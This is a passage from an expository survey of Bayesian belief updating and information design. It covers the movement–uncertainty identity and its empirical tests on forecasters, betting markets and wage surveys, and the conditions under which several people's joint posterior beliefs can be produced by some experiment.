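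To end with a belief of 0.5 or 0.1, the doctor watches until the belief first reaches either value. No other rule gives that distribution, but a distribution with more than two posteriors can usually be produced by several rules. Watching ends in finite time unless the distribution gives some probability to a belief of 0 or 1, in which case the doctor watches forever with positive probability.

All rules that lead to the same distribution take the same time on average. If the signal drifts by one unit per hour and has noise of standard deviation σ over an hour, the average time in hours is

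(σ²/2) × (the average of L(q) over the posteriors q, minus L at the prior), where L(q) = (2q − 1) ln(q / (1 − q)).

For a prior of 0.25 and posteriors of 0.5 and 0.1, this comes to about 0.27σ². Morris and Strack use the formula to turn the problem of when to stop into one of choosing a distribution of posteriors and deducting its cost up front.

With three or more states, one drifting signal can no longer produce every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a cold, influenza or pneumonia, and the signal drifts downwards for a cold, stays level for influenza and drifts upwards for pneumonia. Influenza becomes very unlikely only once the signal has moved a long way, and by then the signal favours either a cold or pneumonia over the other. The signal therefore cannot produce the belief (1/2, 0, 1/2), although a test that reported only whether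 the patient had influenza would produce it two thirds of the time. Morris and Strack use a theorem that Rost proved in 1971 to identify the distributions the signal can produce. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* applies the same theorem to other processes that a person can stop, and describes the possible distributions by comparing the averages of certain functions, much as the convex order does for Blackwell's theorem.

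### Movement and uncertainty

With two states, p(1 − p) measures the doctor's uncertainty, where p is the probability that the patient is ill. This is the variance of a quantity that equals 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. It is 0.25 when p is one half and 0 when the doctor is certain. The *movement* of a belief is the sum of its squared changes over all the rounds. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever experiments produce the evidence.

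Consider a single round in which the belief moves from p to a random value q. Because q averages to p, the expected movement is

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²,

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p².

The two are equal in every round and after every history, so they remain equal when we add the rounds together.

Over a single round, the expected movement is the variance of the posterior, which is 0.0375 for the medical test. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and becomes 0.25 after a positive result or 0.09 after a negative one. Its expected value after the test is 0.15, so the expected fall is also 0.0375. A second 75/25 test adds about 0.0295 to both the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty.

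Movement need not equal the reduction in uncertainty along a single path. If a doctor sees a positive test result and then a negative one, her belief has a movement of 0.125, but she is as uncertain as before. The path with two negatives offsets this, because it reduces uncertainty by more than its movement.

If the truth eventually comes out, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected movement over the whole path is p(1 − p). Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The belief starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands heads, the belief goes to 0.5 and then to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 0.3125. If it lands tails, the belief drops to 0 and the movement is 0.0625. The average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75. Seeing both coins at once gives the same average.

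This fixed budget explains one of the results in *Suspense and Surprise*. Ely and colleagues measure the suspense in a round by a concave function of the variance of the next belief. The expected total of these variances cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, and because the function is concave, suspense is greatest when the variance is the same in every round. In a contest with two equally likely winners and four rounds, the favourite's probability of winning should be 0.75 after the first round, then 0.85, 0.93 and finally 1. The chance that the favourite and the underdog swap places falls from 15% in the second round to 9% and then 7%, while the resulting change in belief grows, a pattern that few existing sports can produce.

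This limit depends on squaring the changes in belief. The sum of absolute changes has no such limit, because many very small changes can add up to any total. A matching identity holds for Shannon entropy, with movement measured instead by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive beliefs.

### Turning the identity into a test

Researchers who study beliefs outside a laboratory usually don't know what evidence people saw or what they should have concluded from it. The identity lets researchers test beliefs without knowing either. They can collect many sequences of beliefs and divide the average movement by the average fall in uncertainty. For Bayesians who judge the chances of signals correctly, the ratio should be close to 1.

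For a single change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − q).

This is positive when the belief moves towards one half and negative when it moves away. A ratio above 1 therefore means beliefs tend to drift back towards one half. The formula gives zero for any change that starts at exactly one half, so it cannot detect unreasonable changes from that point.

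Augenblick and Rabin link the ratio to four common mistakes. Beliefs move too much when people underweight their prior (base-rate neglect) or overweight new signals (overreaction). They move too little when people underweight signals (underreaction) or overweight their prior by enough (a form of confirmation bias). Small mistakes can have large effects. In simulations with twenty 75/25 signals, raising the prior odds to the power 0.95 before each update gives a ratio of 1.14, and a power of 0.85 gives 1.66.

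A calibration check can miss such mistakes. Suppose a forecaster starts at one half, sees a series of 75/25 signals and bases each forecast only on the latest one. Each forecast is then 0.75 or 0.25, and the event happens 75% of the time after the first and 25% of the time after the second, so the forecasts are calibrated. But they keep swinging between the two values without becoming more certain, which shows up in the movement ratio.

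A single sequence of beliefs with very large total movement can be enough to reject Bayesian updating. If the prior is one half and the truth is eventually revealed, expected movement is 0.25. Because movement is never negative, the argument that gave the bound p / q shows that the probability of movement above 5 is at most 0.05. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to about 2.07. There is no similar cutoff for too little movement. In the forecast for the volcano that never erupted, the probability fell in small steps, and making the steps smaller can bring total movement as close to zero as one likes. The practical version of the test therefore averages over many sequences.

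### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data.

| Source | Changes in belief | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs win probabilities for baseball, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair prices during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

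Researchers recruited 3,408 volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. The volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could revise them at any time. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. How much excess movement a person shows also seems to be consistent over time. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between a person's excess movement in the first half of the year and in the second half was 0.71.

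FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates a team's chances from past games in similar situations. Its probabilities moved slightly too little, possibly because the game has changed. If teams with a late lead win more often now than they did then, the algorithm will underestimate their chances. The Betfair ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small bets. A ratio near 1 is evidence about the market, not about any one bettor.

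Careless reporting could produce excess movement even if the underlying beliefs were Bayesian. If each reported belief equals the true one plus a random error with mean zero and variance s², the errors add 2s² to the expected excess. The volunteers' reports would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 around a true belief of one half to account for the whole 20%. Augenblick and Rabin consider errors that large implausible, and point out that if people's actual beliefs fluctuated at random by this much, that would itself be a failure of updating. Rounding has small and erratic effects in their simulations.

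### Wage expectations

A survey about jobs gives a far larger ratio. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, used the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gives to a representative sample of Americans. Three times a year, respondents estimate the best wage offer they might get in the next four months, then divide 100% probability among six ranges around that estimate. The analysis covers 2,456 people who answered at least twice between 2015 and 2019.

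With more than two possibilities, the identity holds for the probability of each range, so Brown and Chan sum the movement and the uncertainty over all six ranges. Movement averaged 0.936 and the fall in uncertainty averaged 0.181, so movement was 518% of what the identity predicts. Merging the six ranges into two raised this figure to 566%.

The ranges in each survey depend on the person's latest estimate, so two answers from the same person are not directly comparable. Brown and Chan fit a smooth curve to the later answer and use it to work out the probabilities of the earlier ranges. They adjust the later answer because the later belief q appears only once in the expression (2p − 1)(p − q), so random errors in it average out. Errors in the earlier belief p, which appears twice, add to the total.

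Brown and Chan then simulated the errors in first answers and found that they would have to total 116 percentage points across the six ranges, out of a possible 200, to explain the result. For example, someone who thought one range had a 70% probability would have to report 12% and spread the other 58 points over the remaining ranges. This calculation assumes that everyone makes errors of the same size. If some people answered almost at random, a smaller average error would be enough.

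A more serious problem is that each answer concerns the four months after its own survey, so the two answers are about different offers. The identity applies only if a person's prospects stay the same between surveys. Brown and Chan found no significant change over time in the offers people reported, but they compared the sample as a whole. Someone who gained a qualification and someone whose industry collapsed should both revise their expectations sharply. Their changes would cancel out in the overall comparison, but both would add to excess movement.

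The answers also contain changes that Bayes' rule can't produce if we take the first answer literally. In 22% to 37% of cases, depending on the cutoff for "likely", people gave a range of wage offers zero probability in one survey and considered it likely in the next. They probably meant that such offers were improbable, and were too sure of it. The survey is good evidence that people hold their first wage expectations with too much confidence or revise them too much, but 518% is an unreliable measure of how much.

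### Weak and strong signals

Laboratory experiments had mostly found the opposite mistake: people changed their minds too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the findings. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades in the same proportion. Each of the 500 participants saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Across questions, the strength of the evidence took sixteen values, from almost uninformative to nearly conclusive.

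Participants overreacted to cards that should have moved them to a belief below about 0.6, and underreacted when the correct belief was above two thirds. If S is the logarithm of a card's likelihood ratio, they acted on average as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. On this curve, a card that justifies a belief of 0.55 leads to a belief of about 0.565, a card that justifies 0.9 leads to about 0.83, and the response is correct at 0.64. A survey of earlier work covered more than 500 versions of such experiments with symmetric signals, and none had used a signal weaker than 0.6, which may be why overreaction had been so hard to find.

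Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way to update but have only a rough sense of how far, so they treat every signal as closer to average strength than it is. Participants who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors on both weak and strong signals, which fits this explanation.

To check the pattern outside the laboratory, they applied the movement test to over five million sports bets and four million prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. They could not observe the strength of market news, so they used the time remaining as a substitute, because a goal early in a match, or a day's trading months before an option expires, usually settles little. In both markets, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty when the outcome was far off, and the excess shrank or reversed near the end. This would also explain why the Betfair ratio was close to 1 overall,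 since early overreaction and late underreaction largely offset each other.

The forecasting volunteers, who followed slow-moving world events over long periods, probably saw mostly weak news too. The wage survey is harder to explain this way. A job offer is stronger evidence about a person's prospects than the general news, so people who received one should have had a lower ratio, but theirs was 5.3, against 5.1 for everyone else. Brown and Chan favour base-rate neglect, partly because people's beliefs moved as much between the second and third surveys as between the first and second, although their beliefs should have been settling down by then.

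How people react to information may also depend on the kind of question they are asked. In the experiments in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants underreacted to information when they inferred a hidden state and overreacted to the same information when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. The volunteers and the wage earners were all forecasting outcomes. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model in which limited attention and imprecise thinking make people overreact in complex settings.

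### What the test assumes

The martingale property holds under people's own probabilities, but signals arrive at their true frequencies, so the test assumes that people judge the chances of signals correctly. Suppose the doctor believes that a medical test is 75/25, but the laboratory has mixed up its samples and the results are coin tosses. The doctor applies Bayes' rule without error and reaches a posterior of 0.5 half of the time and 0.1 the other half. Average movement is 0.0425 and uncertainty falls by only 0.0175, so the ratio is 2.4.

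A wrong prior can have the same effect. Brown and Chan describe a person who gives probability 0.7 to an event that happens half the time and then learns the truth. Average movement is 0.29, while uncertainty falls by only 0.21. The test may miss smaller errors. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the test rejected 6% of samples of 100 sequences, compared with the 5% it would reject with a correct prior.

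## Several people who share one prior

Suppose two doctors each give a patient a 0.5 probability of being ill, and each then receives private information. No experiment can make the first doctor certain of illness and the second certain of health half of the time, and the reverse the other half. Each doctor's belief would be 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages to the prior, so a perfect test could produce either doctor's distribution on its own. The two distributions can't be paired this way because a doctor who becomes certain by Bayes' rule is always right, so the patient would have to be both ill and healthy.

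With several people, an experiment specifies the probability of every combination of private signals in each state. Everyone knows these probabilities and starts from the same prior, but sees only their own signal. The result is a *joint distribution* of posteriors, which lists the combinations of beliefs that can arise and the probability of each. If everyone sees the same signal, they all reach the same belief, and Herings and colleagues point out that Bayes plausibility is still enough for an experiment to produce the distribution. With private signals, each person's own distribution must be Bayes plausible, and the joint distribution must meet further conditions.

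### The agreement theorem

Suppose the first doctor gets a signal in some set B₁ exactly when the second gets a signal in some set B₂. Then their beliefs must have the same average over those cases, because both averages equal the share of patients in those cases who are ill. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) put Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem in this form in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*.

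Aumann's version concerns two people whose beliefs are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's belief, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If they started from the same prior, their beliefs must be equal. This follows from the first version by choosing B₁ and B₂ so that each person's belief is constant on them. For example, one doctor cannot assign probability 1/5 to illness in exactly the cases where the other assigns 2/5, because the share of ill patients in that group would have to be both 20% and 40%.

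Two people with the same prior can know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is equally likely to take each value, and Alice and Bob each form a belief about whether it is either 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is above 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Alice's belief is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob thinks the number might be 3. If it were 3, Alice would think it might be 4, in which case Bob would be certain that it is 1 or 4. Bob's belief is therefore not common knowledge, so the two beliefs can differ.

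A weaker version of the theorem covers posteriors that are nearly common knowledge. Two people have common 0.95-belief of their posteriors if each assigns probability at least 0.95 to the posteriors being what they are, each assigns probability at least 0.95 to the other doing so, and so on. In that case, their posteriors differ by at most 0.05. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) credits this result to Monderer and Samet, and its refinement to Neeman.

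### How far two people can disagree

The opening example breaks the agreement theorem, but many other joint distributions are impossible without breaking it. A more general condition catches them all. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two doctors' beliefs that the patient is ill, and let P₁ and P₂ be their separate distributions. For any two sets of beliefs A and B,

Pr(x₁ ∈ A and x₂ ∉ B) ≥ ∫_A x dP₁(x) − ∫_B x dP₂(x).

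With finitely many beliefs, each integral is a sum of beliefs multiplied by their probabilities. When a doctor believes x, the patient is ill in a share x of cases, so the first integral is the probability that the patient is ill and x₁ is in A. Likewise, the second is the probability that the patient is ill and x₂ is in B. The first minus the second is at most the probability that the patient is ill, x₁ is in A and x₂ is outside B. This is at most the probability that x₁ is in A and x₂ is outside B, whether or not the patient is ill, which gives the inequality.

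In the opening example, let A contain only the belief 1 and B only the belief 0. The left side is 0 because the second doctor's belief is always 0 when the first's is 1. The right side is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the condition fails. For the beliefs 1/5 and 2/5, let the first doctor be the one with the higher belief, and let q be the probability that these beliefs arise. The left side is again 0, and the right side is 2q/5 − q/5 = q/5.

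The inequality also limits partial disagreement. Suppose the prior is 0.5, each doctor ends up at r or 1 − r with equal probability, where r is above 0.5, and the two agree with probability c. Taking A = {r} and B = {1 − r} gives c/2 ≥ r/2 − (1 − r)/2, so

c ≥ 2r − 1.

Doctors whose beliefs are always 0.9 or 0.1 must agree at least 80% of the time. For 0.75 and 0.25, the minimum is 50%.

An experiment reaches this minimum if the two doctors' tests never make a mistake about the same patient. Here are sixteen patients, each of whom has two 75/25 tests:

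| | Both positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ill patients | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 healthy patients | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so a doctor with a positive result learns something about the patient but nothing about the other doctor's belief. If the tests' mistakes were independent given the patient's health, the doctors would agree 62.5% of the time. With weaker tests, the doctors can disagree more often than they agree. At r = 2/3, they can agree as little as a third of the time, and a doctor who believes 2/3 would then expect the other to believe 1/3 in two cases out of three.

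### Why the condition is sufficient

If both doctors' beliefs average to the same prior and the inequality holds for all sets A and B, some experiment produces the joint distribution. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved this in 1995 while studying how to combine experts' opinions. Probability theorists still call feasible distributions *coherent*. Arieli and colleagues showed that the inequality measures how far two people can depart from the agreement theorem.

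Building an experiment means deciding, for each pair of beliefs, how many of the patients who lead to it are ill. Among all patients for whom the first doctor believes x₁, the share who are ill must be x₁, and the same must hold for the second doctor. If there is only one doctor, this requirement determines the number of ill patients at each belief. With two doctors, it sets the total for every row and column of a table, and no cell can hold more ill patients than it has patients. Kellerer proved in 1961, and Strassen restated in 1965, that the table can be filled unless two sets A and B rule it out.

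The table can often be filled in several ways, so the joint distribution does not determine the experiment. Suppose each doctor's belief is 2/3 or 1/3 and the four pairs are equally likely. In one experiment, all patients with two high beliefs are ill, along with a third of the patients with each of the other pairs. In another, no patient with two low beliefs is ill, but two thirds of the patients with each of the other pairs are. If both doctors believe 2/3 and then pool their information, they become certain of illness in the first experiment and stay at 2/3 in the second.

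Checking only intervals of beliefs is not enough. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)*, give this joint distribution for a prior of 0.5:

| First belief | Second belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.475 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.475 | 1 | 0.025 |

The first doctor believes 0.475 exactly when the second doctor's belief is 0 or 1. In those cases the second doctor's belief averages 0.5 rather than 0.475, which the agreement theorem rules out. But any interval that contains both 0 and 1 also contains 0.5, and every choice of intervals passes the test. Ziegler's 2020 condition uses only intervals that start at 0 or end at 1, so it fails to rule out this case, although it is sufficient when each person has at most two beliefs.

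### Independent beliefs

Two people's beliefs can be independent even if each person can end up with any belief between 0 and 1. In one example, two doctors share a prior of 0.5 that a patient is ill. A point (x₁, x₂) in a square with sides of length 1 is drawn uniformly from the triangle where x₁ + x₂ is above 1 if the patient is ill, and uniformly from the other triangle if not. The first doctor sees only x₁ and the second sees only x₂. Given x₁, x₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if x₂ is above 1 − x₁, which has probability x₁. The first doctor's belief is therefore x₁, and by the same reasoning the second's is x₂. These beliefs are independent and uniform, and the doctors would know the patient's condition for certain if they shared them.

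Arieli and colleagues show that if two people's beliefs are independent, identically distributed and symmetric around a prior of 0.5, their joint distribution is feasible exactly when each person's distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the uniform distribution on [0,1]. The condition is sufficient because of the triangles, since adding separate noise to each coordinate can turn the uniform distribution into any mean-preserving contraction of it while keeping the beliefs independent. They prove that it is necessary by showing that any other symmetric distribution violates the inequality when A contains the highest beliefs and B the lowest.

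If each person has two possible beliefs, the most extreme pair is 0.25 and 0.75, as in the table of sixteen patients. A test might instead give each of two doctors a normally distributed reading, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d for the ill and −d for the healthy. The doctors can then have independent beliefs if and only if d is at most about 0.67.

The result does not hold without symmetry. Two people can independently reach a belief of 1 with probability 0.293 and a belief of 0.293 otherwise. The uniform distribution is not a spread of this one, because the top 29.3% of the uniform distribution averages only about 0.85 rather than 1.

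### Trading with any number of people

Arieli and colleagues explain the inequality for two people with an imaginary trade. An object is worth 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. A mediator who knows both doctors' beliefs buys the object from the second doctor at a price of x₂ whenever x₂ is in B, and sells an object to the first doctor at a price of x₁ whenever x₁ is in A. Each doctor trades at the object's expected value given what they know, so neither gains nor loses on average, and the mediator can't gain on average either. The mediator receives ∫_A x dP₁(x) on average and pays ∫_B x dP₂(x). When selling without buying, the mediator must give up an object worth at most 1. If the inequality failed, the mediator would make a profit on average, which is impossible.

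Suppose that two doctors' beliefs are spread evenly over the unit square, except that they are never both below 0.1 or both above 0.9. The mediator buys from the second doctor when that doctor's belief is below 0.5, and sells to the first when that doctor's belief is above 0.5. On average the mediator receives 0.373, pays 0.127 and gives up at most 0.245, which leaves a profit of at least 0.001. No experiment can therefore produce this distribution.

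For any number of people, let the mediator sell aᵢ(xᵢ) units to person i at a price of xᵢ each, where aᵢ(xᵢ) lies between −1 and 1 and a negative number means that the mediator buys. A joint distribution is feasible for some prior if and only if every such plan satisfies

E[Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ) xᵢ − max(0, Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ))] ≤ 0.

The first sum is the mediator's revenue, and the second term is the most that the mediator can lose by supplying extra units.

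With three or more people, checking each pair is not enough. Three independent uniform beliefs pass every check on two people, since the triangles produce any two of them. Suppose the mediator sells a unit to everyone whose belief is above 2/3 and buys one from everyone whose belief is below 1/3. On average, it collects 2/3 after paying for its purchases and pays out at most 5/9 on the units it owes. It therefore gains at least 1/9, so no experiment can produce all three beliefs together.

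Checking only plans that trade whole units is not enough to detect every infeasible distribution either. Suppose three people's beliefs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 3/14, 1/2 or 11/14. This distribution is infeasible, but a computer search found no profitable plan in which each person only buys or only sells, one whole unit at a time. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, note that the inequality with sets does not extend beyond two people.

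### Covariance and polarisation

We saw that two beliefs can tend to move in opposite directions. The covariance measures this tendency, and it has a lower limit. Let p be the prior, let X be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and write u = X − p, u₁ = x₁ − p and u₂ = x₂ − p. Because each belief is correct on average, E[u u₁] = E[u₁²] and E[u u₂] = E[u₂²]. A square is never negative, so

0 ≤ E[(u₁ + u₂ − u/2)²] = 2E[u₁u₂] + E[u²]/4.

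Since E[u₁u₂] is the covariance and E[u²] = p(1 − p), the covariance is at least −p(1 − p)/8, which is −1/32 when the prior is 0.5. Arieli and colleagues prove the bound geometrically, treating beliefs as projections of X.

An experiment reaches a covariance of −1/32 by giving the first doctor the 75/25 test and telling the second doctor the truth only when that test is wrong. The second doctor therefore either learns that the first doctor's result is wrong or stays at 0.5. The pairs of posteriors are (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5) with probability 3/8 each, and (0.25, 1) and (0.75, 0) with probability 1/8 each.

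Kravchenko (2024), in *Coherent distributions*, shows that −p(1 − p)/8 is the exact lower limit on the covariance for priors from 1/3 to 2/3. Below 1/3 the limit is −(p(1 − p)/(1 + p))², and above 2/3 it is the same formula with 1 − p in place of p. At a prior of 0.25 the covariance can therefore fall to −0.0225, slightly short of the −0.0234 that the first formula gives.

The same algebra limits polarisation, the distance between the two beliefs. Starting from (u₁ + u₂ − u)² instead gives

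E[(x₁ − x₂)²] ≤ p(1 − p).

Telling one doctor everything and the other nothing reaches this limit.

The best experiment can change if larger gaps count for more. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and we maximise the average of the gap raised to some power. Kravchenko finds that telling only one doctor is best for powers up to about 2.26. For the cube of the gap, telling only one doctor gives an average of 0.125, but the highest possible average is 0.171. A simple way to do better than 0.125 is to tell one doctor, chosen at random, if the patient is healthy, and neither doctor if the patient is ill. An informed doctor's belief is then 0 and an uninformed doctor's is 2/3, so the beliefs are 2/3 apart half of the time and the average cube is 0.148.

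Burdzy and Pitman showed that, for d above one half, the posteriors of two people who share a prior differ by at least d with probability at most 2(1 − d)/(2 − d). The posteriors can therefore differ by 2/3 or more at most half of the time, and by 0.9 or more at most 2/11 of the time.

### Why two beliefs each may not be enough

With one receiver and two states, a sender never needs more than two posteriors, because every Bayes plausible distribution is a mixture of Bayes plausible distributions with at most two beliefs each. With two receivers, the distributions that are not mixtures of others can be much more complicated.

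Arieli and colleagues construct one with infinitely many pairs. The prior is 0.5. If the patient is healthy, draw a whole number K that equals k with probability 2/3ᵏ, and if the patient is ill, with probability 1/2ᵏ. The second doctor learns K. The first doctor learns K if the patient is healthy and K + 1 if the patient is ill. The first four pairs are:

| First belief | Second belief | State | Probability |
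|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/7 | Healthy | 1/3 |
| 9/13 | 3/7 | Ill | 1/4 |
| 9/13 | 9/17 | Healthy | 1/9 |
| 27/35 | 9/17 | Ill | 1/8 |

Each pair shares a belief with the next, and that belief fixes the ratio of the two pairs' probabilities. The first doctor's belief of 0 means that everyone in the first pair is healthy. For the second doctor's belief of 3/7 to be correct, the second pair must contain only ill patients and have probability 1/4. The first doctor's belief of 9/13 then determines the third pair, and the same reasoning determines every later pair. No other feasible distribution uses only these pairs, so this one cannot be a mixture of others.

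Kravchenko shows that long chains of this kind can be a sender's best choice even for simple payoffs. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the sender earns (x₁ − x₂)² − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1)², which rewards beliefs that are far apart and penalizes pairs whose average is far from the prior. One best distribution has six pairs: (1/6, 1), (1/6, 2/3), (1/2, 2/3), (1/2, 1/3), (5/6, 1/3) and (5/6, 0), with probabilities 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32. The two beliefs add up to 7/6 when the patient is ill and to 5/6 otherwise. Heavier penalties for imbalance lead to longer chains.

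Arieli and colleagues left open whether an unmixable distribution could give every single pair of beliefs probability zero. Cichomski and Osękowski (2023) construct one that does in *On the existence of extreme coherent distributions with no atoms*. The two beliefs are either equal or related by a function that doubles small beliefs and folds large ones back towards zero, so almost every starting belief leads to an endless chain. The pairs in such distributions always fit into a set with zero area, which limits how complicated the distributions can be.

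### More than two states

Herings and colleagues find that, with any finite number of states, a combination of beliefs can have positive probability in some experiment if and only if at least one state is possible according to everyone. Suppose a patient has a cold, influenza or pneumonia, and three doctors have each ruled out a different one. Any two doctors agree that some illness is possible, but no illness is possible according to all three, so this combination of beliefs cannot occur. With two states, the rule excludes only combinations in which one person is certain of one state and another is certain of the other. One person can therefore assign a state probability 1 while another assigns it 0.001.

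A joint distribution of beliefs is feasible exactly when a system of linear equations has a nonnegative solution. The unknowns are the probabilities of each state occurring together with each combination of beliefs. For each combination, they must add up to its required probability. They must also make each person's belief match the probabilities of the states given that the person holds that belief. A computer can check whether a solution exists. Stephen Morris extended the no-trade condition to any finite number of states in 2020.

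### Looking at one state at a time

These conditions become much simpler if we specify a separate joint distribution of beliefs for each state. Arieli and colleagues prove in their paper on conditional beliefs that a collection of these distributions is feasible if and only if each person's own distributions, one for each state, could come from a one-person experiment. Within a state, different people's beliefs can be related in any way.

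The proof constructs an experiment for each person separately, then links the signals within each state to produce the required joint distribution. Linking the signals does not change anyone's beliefs, because each person's updating depends only on how often their own signal occurs in each state. In the table of sixteen patients, for example, the two tests' mistakes fell on different patients, but each test's error rates stayed the same. The error rates limit how often the doctors can disagree, because if both are usually right, they must usually agree.

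A sender who wants to influence several people can therefore choose each person's experiment first and then the best way to link the signals in each state. The second step is *optimal transport*, the problem of finding the best way to match two or more given distributions. Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and a manager wants at least one of two workers to stay optimistic when it is in trouble. If the manager tells them nothing, both give the project a 0.5 chance of being sound. The manager does better by warning one worker, chosen at random, when the project is in trouble and warning nobody when it is sound. A worker who hears nothing then gives the project a 2/3 chance of being sound, and at least one worker always hears nothing.

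### The beliefs of a population

An opinion poll may show how many people hold each belief but not who they are. Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, study which distributions of such results are feasible. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and everyone ends up at 0.25 or 0.75. Each person reaches 0.75 with probability 0.75 if the patient is ill and 0.25 if not, so the share of people at 0.75 must average 0.75 if the patient is ill and 0.25 if not. A distribution of the share is feasible if and only if it is a mean-preserving spread of these two values with equal weights. An experiment can produce such a distribution by drawing the number of people who will reach 0.75, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then choosing those people at random.

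With nine people, the number whose belief is 0.75 can be uniformly distributed from 0 to 9, because in the lower half of these outcomes the average share of people at 0.75 is 2/9, which is below 1/4. It cannot be uniformly distributed from 1 to 8, because that average is then 5/18, which is above 1/4. The test has the same form for any number of people and states, but becomes harder to apply as the number of possible beliefs grows.

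The same test shows that at most three people can have independent beliefs of 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose three fair coins are tossed, the patient is ill if most of them land heads, and each doctor sees a different coin. A doctor who sees heads believes 0.75, one who sees tails believes 0.25, and their beliefs are independent because the coins are. With four people, even if the patient were ill in exactly the half of cases with the most people at 0.75, the average share at 0.75 when the patient is ill would be only 0.6875, and Bayes' rule requires 0.75. More generally, independent beliefs become impossible for any informative distribution once there are enough people, because the share who are optimistic would be nearly the same in every case, although it has to be higher when the state is good.

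Some distributions of beliefs are impossible if we specify who holds each belief but possible if we don't. Suppose that, with equal probability, either two of three doctors believe 1/3 and the other believes 2/3, or two believe 2/3 and the other believes 1/3. An experiment can produce this distribution if the odd one out can vary, but the agreement theorem rules it out if the same doctor is always the odd one out.

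Arieli and Babichenko measure polarisation by the variance of beliefs across the population. The expected variance is at most p(1 − p)/4, and when the number of people is even, telling half of them everything and the rest nothing reaches this limit. The best experiment for an odd number of people is unknown. With three people and a prior of 0.5, telling each person either everything or nothing gives an expected variance of at most 1/18, or about 0.0556. An experiment that fully informs one person and gives each of the other two a belief of 1/3 or 2/3 raises this to 14/243, or about 0.0576.

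### One person with several sources

Similar difficulties arise for one person who may see any subset of several sources, such as a doctor who does not yet know which test results will arrive. Each subset produces its own distribution of posteriors, which must average to the prior, and adding a source to the subset must produce a mean-preserving spread of that distribution.

With two sources, these conditions are also sufficient. A designer can take the signal that the doctor should have after seeing both results and garble it separately to make each result. The designer then prints the original signal in code on the first report and the key on the second. Each report alone reveals only its own garbled result, but together they reveal the original signal. The conditions are also sufficient if the sources always arrive in the same order, because each new result then only has to split the beliefs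 that came before it.

When there are more sources and they can arrive in any order, the subsets of sources a person might have seen overlap. The belief after source 1 has to be an average of the beliefs after sources 1 and 2, and also of the beliefs after sources 1 and 3. Each of these has to be consistent with the beliefs after the other subsets. Arieli and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica that the feasible families of distributions have no simple description, even for a single person.

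## Beliefs that do not average to the prior

Suppose doctors who start at 0.25 give the 75/25 test to many patients, and end up at 0.5 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. Their beliefs average 0.3. By the central theorem, this cannot happen if the doctors have the right prior, know how often each result comes up and apply Bayes' rule, so at least one of these assumptions is false. The average alone is not enough to tell which. Half of the patients may be ill instead of a quarter, the laboratory may be tossing coins instead of testing samples, or the doctors may revise their beliefs in some other way.

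### Misjudging how often signals occur

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, which he revised in 2024, works out how little Bayes' rule excludes when people may be wrong about the signals. An analyst observes the beliefs of a large group before and after each member receives a private signal. Everyone has the same prior and reacts to signals in the same way, and the analyst measures their beliefs without error. But the analyst doesn't know how likely people thought each signal was. Let μ̄ be the average posterior. Bayes' rule, combined with some view of the signals, can explain these beliefs if and only if there is a constant c such that

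μ̄(A) ≤ c μ0(A) for every set A of states.

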